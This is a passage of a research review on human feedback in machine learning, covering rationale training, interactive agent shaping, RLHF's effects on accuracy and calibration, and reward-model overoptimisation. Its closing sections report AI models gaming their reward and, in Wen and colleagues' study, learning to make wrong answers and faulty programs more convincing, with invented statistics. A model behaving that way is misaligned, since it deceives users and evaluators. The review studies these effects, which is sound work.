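The same question applies to text classifiers, where people highlight words as rationales instead of marking regions of an image. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) first tested whether rationales contain anything a model can use. They trained BERT, a language model, on ordinary labels and tested it on passages from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. When they deleted everything except the human rationale from the test passages, accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. The gain disappeared when they also removed about 40% of the highlighted words, but adding an equal number of irrelevant words lowered accuracy much less.

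Test passages normally come without highlights, so the model has to learn to find the relevant words itself. The obvious approach trains one part of the model to predict which words are relevant and another to answer from those words alone. On MultiRC this scored 67.0%, below the 68.1% of ordinary BERT. Carton and colleagues then penalized the model more for missing a relevant word than for including an irrelevant one. They also had it select whole sentences instead of single words, and tagged the unimportant text instead of hiding it. The best version reached 71.2%.

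Gains on other datasets were smaller. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.5%. On e-SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 89.7% to 90.1%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

Each winner was the best of 72 versions, or 36 for e-SNLI, so part of these gains may be luck. If 72 equally good models differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would beat the average by about 1.2 points, which is nearly the whole gain on FEVER. The MultiRC result is more reliable, because an analysis of all the versions attributed a gain of 1.2 to 1.7 points to each of the three changes.

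Rationales can also give away the answer. A model trained on both full texts and rationales scored close to 100% on e-SNLI when given only the human rationales. Carton and colleagues think this is probably because the annotators followed different highlighting instructions for each label, so which words they highlighted revealed the label. Learning from such highlights won't help a model classify new texts that nobody has highlighted.

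Marked regions often helped most on unfamiliar images, and there is similar evidence for text. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained models on two tasks and six datasets to give weight to the words that people considered important, known as rationales. Accuracy hardly changed on texts like those in training, but it rose considerably on new datasets and on other tests of generalisation. They also compared ways of using annotators' time and found that collecting rationales improved results on unfamiliar text more than collecting extra labels did, which is direct evidence against the claim that extra labels are always the better use of that time.

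General hints from a person also helped, even when nobody annotated individual examples. The central blob was one such hint for faces, and Joshi and colleagues obtained gains from another, a list of important words that a program applied to every text.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) describe the earlier results as mixed, and theirs were too. They trained four language models on 14 versions of six classification tasks, penalizing a model when its attention differed from the human rationale. Average scores improved on 6 to 8 of the 14 versions, depending on the model, but most of those improvements were unreliable. Going by the shares they report, only 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task version improved consistently over three runs, and five of those were BERT's.

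BERT improved most at recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data. Its score rose by 14% on these topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones. Two of the other three models did not improve on either kind of topic. Highlights may help an older model more than a newer one, but two models of similar size and different design are too few to establish that.

If the gains came from the knowledge in the rationales, more informative rationales should help more. Kamp and colleagues measured how informative a rationale was by how well it supported the right answer without the rest of the text. This measure did not predict which tasks would benefit. It may be flawed, because deleting most of a text leaves fragments unlike anything the model trained on.

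Their hate-speech data had several annotators per text, so they could run a small test of whose highlights to use. Including every word that any annotator had highlighted mostly worked better than including only the words that all of them had highlighted. This matches Ali and colleagues' finding that discarding dissenting ratings made training less effective, but the longer rationales may also have helped because they were less likely to miss a relevant word.

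### A control that keeps everything but the knowledge

None of these experiments fully separates what people know from the other properties of their marks. Random noise has the wrong shape, and a machine-made outline may itself contain knowledge of what matters. A better control would reuse the human marks and break only their connection with the image. The experiment needs four versions of the same classifier:

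1. One trains on labels alone, with ordinary regularisers.
2. One also receives each image's human marks, moved to a random position.
3. One receives the human marks from a different image with the same label.
4. One receives each image's own marks.

The second version keeps the size and shape of the marks, so any gain over the first comes from regularisation. The third adds knowledge of where the important regions usually are. Only the fourth adds knowledge about each particular image, so its gain over the third is what an annotator contributes by examining every example.

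All four versions need an equally thorough search for the best settings and a test on data from a new source. The researchers should also report training accuracy, since a sharp fall would suggest the kind of forgetting seen in visual question answering. Chest X-rays would be a better task than aligned portraits, because an abnormality can appear in many places, while marks from one face fit almost any other. In Boyd and colleagues' X-ray tests, AUC varied between runs by about 0.01 or less with human maps and outlines, so ten runs of each version should be enough to detect a difference of 0.01.

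If the third version did as well as the fourth, some of the gain would still come from human knowledge, but a developer could get that knowledge from one expert's general instructions instead of marks on thousands of images.

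## Does live guidance by people help a model learn?

People can also guide a model while it trains, responding to its latest mistakes instead of marking examples in advance. Researchers have mostly tried this with agents, programs that choose a series of actions, such as the moves in a game. Many games keep score automatically, so an experimenter can check whether guidance improved the agent's play or only made it more pleasing to the person guiding it.

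### A trainer's running scores

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a reward that the task provides, such as points in a game. The reward often comes long after the actions that earned it, so the agent has to work out which actions to credit. Knox and Stone (2009) argued in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that an attentive trainer removes most of this problem. The trainer can consider a move's long-term effects and score it moments later, so the agent can tell roughly which actions the score refers to.

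The TAMER method trains an agent on a person's scores instead of the task's own reward. Its reward model, Ĥ(s, a), predicts the trainer's score for action a in situation s. When the trainer gives a score h, the agent calculates the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and adjusts the model to reduce it. The agent then takes whichever action has the highest predicted score. If the trainer gives no score, the model stays as it is, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. In two test tasks, agents trained this way by people with no technical expertise needed fewer attempts to reach a good standard than agents that learned alone.

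A TAMER agent is designed only to maximize its trainer's approval, so Knox and Stone expected its performance to depend on how much the trainer knew. But people can often judge a game better than they can play it. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), which used a neural network to predict the trainer's feedback, nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the video game Bowling. Every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score, though each trainer's average came from only two games.

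Trainers also make mistakes and change their standards. A survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describes a method for each problem. The first, Advise, assumes that each verdict of "right" or "wrong" is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" verdicts than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is right is

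C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If each verdict has an 80% chance of being right (C = 0.8), a lead of one verdict gives an 80% chance that the majority is right, and a lead of three gives 98%. A few repeated judgements can therefore make up for an unreliable trainer.

The second method, COACH, accounts for trainers who raise their standards as the agent improves. A trainer may praise a beginner's decent move and later criticise the same move because the agent can now do better. TAMER treats these as conflicting scores for one action, whereas COACH takes each score to mean how much better or worse the action was than the agent's current behaviour, so praise for the same move should fade as the agent improves.

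### Why comparisons can beat the true reward

It is impractical for people to score an agent constantly when it needs thousands of hours of play. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, reduced the work by asking people for preference comparisons, an approach developers later adapted for language models. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained on the model's scores and produced new clips. Because people kept judging the agent's latest behaviour, they could correct the reward model when the agent exploited its errors.

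The contractors spent three to five seconds on a typical pair and no more than five hours on a task. They judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior that is hard to write a reward for by hand.

Christiano and colleagues also used Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks that already had a programmed reward. They hid this "true" reward from the guided agents and used it to measure how well those agents did. They hoped the guided agents would do almost as well as agents trained directly on the true reward, but on some tasks the guided agents did better. They suggest that human feedback may provide a "better-shaped reward". Some of the advantage could also come from training on a learned reward model, whoever makes the comparisons.

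Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. Suppose a maze has ten junctions with two exits each, one wrong turn ends the attempt, and the only reward is for reaching the treasure. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average, and until it first succeeds, it learns nothing about which turns were right. If a trainer scores every turn, the agent can learn the whole route after at most ten mistakes.

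Careless shaping can change which behaviour earns the most. If a trainer gives one point for every step towards the treasure and nothing for a step away, an agent that maximises its total can walk back and forth forever. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Each position s gets a potential Φ(s), such as minus its distance from the treasure, and a move from s to s′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over an attempt of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

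Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every term in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is zero wherever an attempt ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's choices can't affect that number, so the best behaviour is the same as before.

A person's scores may not follow this formula. TAMER avoids the back-and-forth problem differently, because its agent picks the action with the highest immediate score instead of trying to accumulate points. The problem can return when an agent adds a trainer's scores to the task's reward and maximises the total.

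### GUIDE and its 50 trainers

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for ways to use both a trainer's scores and the task's reward. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, added the two together. Their trainers moved a mouse up and down a scale instead of pressing keys as they watched the agent, so every step received a graded score. The program matched each score to what the agent had done one or two seconds earlier, to allow for reaction time.

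Fifty adults with no experience of the method guided agents for ten minutes on each of three games: Bowling, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek. In Find Treasure, the agent searches a maze it can see only in part, and in Hide-and-Seek, it has to catch a moving opponent. A neural network learned to imitate the scores each trainer gave and took the trainer's place for another ten minutes.

All the methods performed about equally well at Bowling. In the two maze games, guided agents had success rates up to 30% higher than the same algorithm without guidance, and matched that algorithm's performance in half the training time. The 30% figure seems to apply only to agents guided by the 15 trainers who did best on a set of cognitive tests. In the same comparison, GUIDE was 50% ahead of an updated Deep TAMER, while the average for all 50 trainers was at most 40 points ahead. That average was still well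 above the result without guidance.

People who scored higher on the six cognitive tests, which covered skills such as reaction time and spatial reasoning, tended to train better agents. The best predictors were a test of mentally rotating shapes and another of fitting them together, while quick reactions were associated with success at Hide-and-Seek. These are correlations, and people who concentrated harder may have done better at both the tests and the training. Still, they suggest that results from a few trainers, or from the researchers themselves, may not apply to the public.

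Guidance seems to have helped partly by improving exploration. After two minutes of feedback, the guided agents in Find Treasure uncovered the maze faster than unguided ones. This difference disappeared later in training, so guidance helped agents learn to explore sooner but didn't make them better at it in the end. Training lasted only twenty minutes, which is too short to tell whether the unguided agents would eventually have caught up in success rate too.

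Zhang and colleagues also tried a hand-written rule that rewarded exploration while the target was out of sight and closeness to the target once it came into view. Agents trained with this rule did better than those trained by people, because the rule was never late or inconsistent. If an expert can write such a rule, nobody needs to watch the agent. But writing one takes knowledge of the task and often much trial and error, so live scores are more useful when nobody knows what the rule should be. The comparison didn't include agents that received random scores, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the trainers' judgement.

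### Rearranging a classifier's internal map

*Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) lets users steer a classifier during training by changing how it represents examples internally. The tool shows each example as a dot on a flat map, where dots lie close together if the model represents them similarly. Users can drag single dots or move a whole class. Training then gives equal weight to classifying examples correctly and to matching the user's arrangement, as measured by each class's centre, spread and separation from the others.

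Fourteen people used the tool on two tasks: sorting small photographs into ten classes and recognising physical activities from wearable sensors. They received models that had already trained for 25 passes through the data, and rearranged the map at four points in training. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points to 87.3% on the photographs and by about 2.2 points to 75% on the activities. These figures appear to come from the best user on each task, so the typical gain was smaller.

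Even the worst user's model beat the unguided one. If guidance made no difference, a single unguided run would come last of 15 on both tasks only about once in 225 times. But users saw the accuracy on the validation images after each round, and Geissler and colleagues measured the result on the same images, so users could have adjusted their strategy to suit those images.

The users' strategies often conflicted. Most users pulled dots towards the centre of their class, and many pushed classes apart. Others moved similar classes closer together, putting animals on one side and vehicles on the other. One user reversed an earlier strategy to see what would happen. Geissler and colleagues warn that such choices can impose a person's own categories on a model, although they didn't measure any resulting harm.

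If opposite arrangements all helped, the users' intuition may not have been the cause. Pulling the examples of each class together is a form of regularisation that a program could apply alone. The experiment needed one control in which a program pulled every class together and another in which it moved the dots at random. Without these controls, the result shows that this kind of training can help a little, but not that a person has to guide it.

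### Human review of AI agents that train models

AI agents can now carry out a whole training project, and people can guide the agent instead of the model it trains. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 projects in which agents had ten hours to improve a small language model. The agents fixed bugs and adjusted settings competently, but they changed their strategy (the training algorithm, the source of data or the order of stages) in only 2.1% of the steps from one training run to the next.

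Lim and colleagues then had a person review an agent's plan before training began. The agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had to improve a model's score on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. It proposed supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the reviewer told it to spend most of its time on reinforcement learning instead. The agent did so, and it dropped the short SFT stage left in the plan after finding that the model didn't need it. But the score peaked within the first few training runs, and later runs mostly scored zero. The review produced no lasting gain because the agent kept to the reviewer's strategy as rigidly as agents usually keep to their own.

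An instruction in the middle of a project had a larger effect. For each of three tests, Lim and colleagues returned to a saved point in one finished project and told the agent to switch to a particular strategy that included reinforcement learning. In a separate attempt from the same point, they only asked it to reconsider. All versions had the same time left.

| Test | Agent continued alone | Asked to reconsider | Told which strategy to use |
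|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8% | 48.0%, on a sample of 150 questions | 65.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The request to reconsider is a good control because it interrupts the agent without supplying an answer. The agent kept using SFT after each such request, so the gain must have come from naming the new strategy. However, Lim and colleagues chose the strategy and the moment to switch after the original project had finished. A live supervisor would not have that hindsight. Each test also used only one project, and the gain on AIME is too small to mean much.

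An AI evaluator could also identify the better strategy. In comparable projects, it suggested a change of strategy 21 times, and the agent followed none of these suggestions. On HumanEval, it recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 reports. The human instruction may have worked because it was an order, while the evaluator's reports were only advice. If so, a program that forces the agent to act on such advice could have a similar effect. The advice would still need to be good, since some algorithm changes that agents made unprompted lowered their scores.

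### How giving feedback changes people's view of a model

Someone who corrects a model also forms an opinion of how accurate it is, and that opinion can be wrong. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested this with a simulated face detector. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs, with boxes around the supposed faces. They had drawn the boxes themselves and deliberately drew them wrong in 18 of the 90 photographs.

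The experiment varied the participants' task and the detector's accuracy. Some participants corrected the boxes and believed that the detector learned from their corrections between rounds. The others only said whether the detector was right or wrong on each photograph, and believed that their answers went to the researchers. The detector's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%.

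Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected the detector trusted it less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy. They had expected corrections to increase trust if the detector seemed to improve in response, but they found no sign that the effect depended on whether it was improving. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. They suggest that correcting an error makes it easier to remember, since fixing a box took more work than confirming that a photograph was correct.

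The two groups differed both in the work they did and in whether they thought the detector was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated these factors in an experiment with 107 people, keeping the detector's accuracy at 80%. Believing that the detector learned made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think the detector had got worse, but the effect on their accuracy estimates fell just short of statistical significance, and the effect on trust was not significant. The abstract's claim that feedback lowered perceived accuracy and trust is therefore stronger than the results support. Two of the four groups reused data from 2020, so the experiment is not an independent replication.

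Two further experiments used a program that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the five words that most influenced its decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the decision and rated the words, and some also chose better words. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy among the 144 people recruited online and the 94 from a university computer science department. On average, participants thought the program had improved over the three rounds, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. In the face detector experiment, where accuracy was also fixed at 80%, participants on average thought the program had got worse.

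Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity. A face is either in the box or not, so a correction points out a clear error, while choosing the most relevant words feels more like teaching the program one's own way of thinking. But the tasks differed in other ways, and no experiment varied subjectivity alone. Only the text program gave reasons for its decisions, which may have made it seem more competent. Participants could also improve its list of words when its decision was right, so the extra work didn't draw their attention only to errors.

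None of these systems learned from the feedback, which let the researchers isolate its effect on users. In a real product, users' corrections could make a model more accurate while lowering their opinion of it. A developer who relied on users' impressions might abandon a method that worked or keep one that only seemed to help.

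## Does preference training make language models more accurate or only more convincing?

People's impressions of accuracy matter even more for language models, because preference training uses those impressions as the reward. A rater may choose an answer because it is correct, or because it is longer, clearer or more confident. Researchers need to measure correctness independently of raters' preferences to find out which of these qualities a model has learned.

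### Gains on summaries and instructions

RLHF had an early success in summarization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion site, and used them to train language models. Raters preferred summaries by one of these models, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the human-written summaries, the figure was 43%.

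The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of their lead over models trained by imitation. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the larger preference-trained model's summaries to the post authors' own about 65% of the time.

Accuracy also improved, but only in the sense that the summaries stayed closer to the post. Raters scored accuracy, coverage and readability separately, and the preference-trained models did better on all three, with the largest gain in coverage. The reward model had learned something about content, since the larger version scored the correct summary higher 97.2% of the time when the researchers reversed the roles of the people in it. But it also favoured longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the better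 version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred that version 76.4% of the time.

These results don't fully isolate the effect of preferences. The comparisons took raters thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality example summaries for the imitating model. That model learned from summaries Reddit users had written, so some of the preference-trained model's lead may come from better human data rather than from preferences specifically.

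InstructGPT extended the method to instructions in general. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Part of the margin arose because GPT-3 handles a request poorly without examples. At the largest size, InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 examples to help it follow instructions.

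On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. GPT-3 is the base model, so the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that came before RLHF may account for some or all of the improvement.

### Test scores before and after RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues also ran standard tests at each stage of training. The table gives the largest models' scores out of 100 when the prompt included a few worked examples. The last column is for the final InstructGPT model, which was also trained on some of GPT-3's original training text during RLHF.

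| Test | Base GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF plus original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

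The TruthfulQA score counts answers that an automatic grader judged both true and informative. Nearly all of the gain came after SFT, so preference training probably caused it. The size of the gain is less certain, because Ouyang and colleagues reported a small improvement when people graded the answers, and Li and colleagues later found that RLHF made some other models less truthful.

The losses are also hard to interpret. The first three tests score how much the model's words overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence can lose points. But style can't explain every loss. Accuracy also fell on a test of what a pronoun refers to, with two choices per question, from 77.9% after SFT to 65.4% after RLHF, although that test has only 104 questions.

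Practising on the original text adds a third term to the quantity that training maximises:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ SFT model) + γ × average log-probability of the original text

The coefficient γ sets how much weight the pretraining text gets during training. When Ouyang and colleagues instead strengthened the KL penalty in a small model, raising its coefficient β to 100 times the usual value, the performance losses on SQuADv2 and DROP remained and the reward dropped sharply. Adding pretraining text may also do some harm, since the TruthfulQA score was lower with it than without it.

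GPT-4's exam results hardly changed after RLHF. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from its original training. GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA rose considerably after RLHF, but OpenAI hadn't checked whether the RLHF data contained questions from that test.

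GPT-4 was much less well calibrated after RLHF and the rest of its later training than before. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 80%. The base model came close to this on a sample of academic multiple-choice questions.

### More confidence without more knowledge

A common explanation is that RLHF mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. At the exact optimum, RLHF only reweights answers that the starting model could already give. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports a widely accepted view that SFT, similarly, unlocks abilities without adding new ones. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which fits this explanation. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in French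 and answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained little of either.

Preference training can make a model more accurate in use even when it only draws out an ability the model already has. If a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of five and raters recognise the right solution, training can make that solution its usual answer. If raters can't tell right solutions from wrong ones, the same training may only make the model more confident.

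For example, take a set of two-choice questions where the base model gives one answer a probability of 70%, and that answer is right on 70% of the questions. The model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that raters know no more than the model does and choose its favoured answer in 70% of comparisons on every question. The reward gap is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and RLHF changes the odds of the favoured answer from 7/3 to

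(7/3) × (7/3)^(1/β)

| β | Probability the model gives its favoured answer | Share of questions on which that answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 84% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 70% |

The favoured answer is no more accurate than before, but the model now gives it with near certainty. This matches GPT-4's results, where exam scores stayed level while calibration got worse. To raise accuracy, raters would have to recognise the 30% of questions on which the favoured answer is wrong.

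A model can also state its confidence in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the probabilities GPT-4 wrote in its replies were substantially better calibrated than the ones it assigned to its answers. Some information about the model's uncertainty therefore remains after RLHF, and a user can obtain it by asking.

Results for smaller models are mixed. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of SFT and RLHF versions of two open models. RLHF reduced the error in five of six comparisons for Llama 3 8B, but increased it slightly on all three tests when Mistral 7B answered directly.

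Llama 3's largest improvement was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the model reasoned step by step, RLHF raised its accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and reduced its calibration error from 43.7 to 25.7 points. If a model is overconfident throughout, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, Llama 3's average confidence was about 98% before RLHF and nearly 100% afterwards. Its calibration improved because it solved more problems, while its confidence stayed far too high.

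The gain in accuracy is much larger than GPT-4's exam results would suggest. But the comparison doesn't include a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model with the same amount of extra training, so it can't show that the preferences caused the gain.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

A reward model only approximates its raters' preferences, so a language model trained against it can learn to score well without producing text that raters prefer. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarising models against one reward model, varying the KL penalty to control how strongly each was optimised. Light optimisation produced summaries that raters liked better. Stronger optimisation produced worse ones, and eventually raters preferred the summaries with lower predicted scores. Researchers call this overoptimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being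 a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a language model's quality rises and falls as it is optimised against a reward model. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this large one. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked the large one's score as the "true" quality.

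Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, and let the starting model's true score be 0. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the results:

picking the best of n answers: true score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a and b are positive constants that depend on the method and the reward model. The gain peaks where the slope is zero. For picking the best answer, the slope is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b × ln d − b, so the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times as far.

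The table shows the curve for reinforcement learning with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4.

| KL divergence from the starting model | True score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 (the peak) | 1.79 |
| 64 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 0 |
| 225 | −1.25 |

The smaller reward model's own score kept rising, so a developer who looked only at that score would see no reason to stop.

Gao and colleagues proposed the formula for picking the best answer after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then used it to successfully predict results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

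Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than guessing. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the true score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Simple random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Among answers with a given score, the average true quality is then

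score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of any increase in the score reflects an increase in quality. Quality then rises more slowly than the score but never falls. It would fall only with a different kind of error, for instance if the reward model overrates length and answers keep getting longer as training continues.

Methods that skip the reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. A quadratic curve in d fits about as well, so the formula's logarithm may not be essential. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues didn't find an explicit rule for the effect of more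 preference data. A developer would need such a rule to decide how many comparisons to pay for.

Overoptimisation is a separate problem from raters approving wrong answers. The "true" score in these experiments predicts approval, so a model with the highest "true" score may still make every error that its raters like. A reward model that predicted approval more accurately would reproduce those errors more reliably.

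### Less variety, and better results on unfamiliar inputs

Strong optimisation also narrows the range of a model's answers. In the earlier example, where raters were split 70:30, training with β = 0.1 almost eliminated the answer the minority preferred.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind PRISM, compared the stages of training in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They found that RLHF models gave less varied outputs than SFT models but performed better on inputs unlike their training data. Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar benefit when their largest model, trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

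One possible reason is that SFT trains a model to continue text that people wrote. When the model later continues its own text, an early mistake can lead to a situation that its training did not cover. RLHF scores the model on its own answers, so its training includes those situations.

The advantage over SFT may also depend on the SFT data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of SFT's apparent memorising to training prompts that always use the same wording. With varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tests. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT could generalise better than reinforcement learning when it used a carefully mixed dataset and the same number of generated answers. These papers concern reinforcement learning in general, so they are only indirect evidence about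 human preferences. But they suggest that some of the benefit Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found could come from better examples instead of preference comparisons.

Training without human feedback can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in the next word from variety in whole outputs, and finds that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reward-based training affect them differently. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies the loss of variety in models whose rewards come from automatic checks. This loss can reduce accuracy when a user samples many solutions and keeps one that passes a test, because repeating a wrong solution doesn't improve the chance of finding a correct one.

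### Wrong answers that people accept

Whether preference training favours correct answers depends on how well raters judge correctness. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that overall preference scores give too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. When they varied the assertiveness of answers, raters preferred the more assertive ones, and assertiveness distorted their judgements of how many errors an answer contained. They also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

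Instructions to raters can also make a model less assertive. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the model hedged too much. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model replied that there was no clear answer and then described the theories of "some experts", which shows that cautious wording can also make nonsense sound informed.

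Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested directly whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks with known answers:

- Question answering: the model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited online, all native English speakers, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them.
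- Programming: the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on tests of their own.

The evaluators judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements. For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they based the reward on whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. People in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, using an average of 2.4 simple tests.

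Accuracy barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval rose. The table's last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
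| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first experiment, the evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540).

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more coherent, with invented statistics and quotations that seemed to fit. Incorrect programs became harder to read and passed evaluators' tests. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The pre-RLHF version had passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer structure let the evaluator find the error.

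### A flaw in the question-answering experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive any of the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

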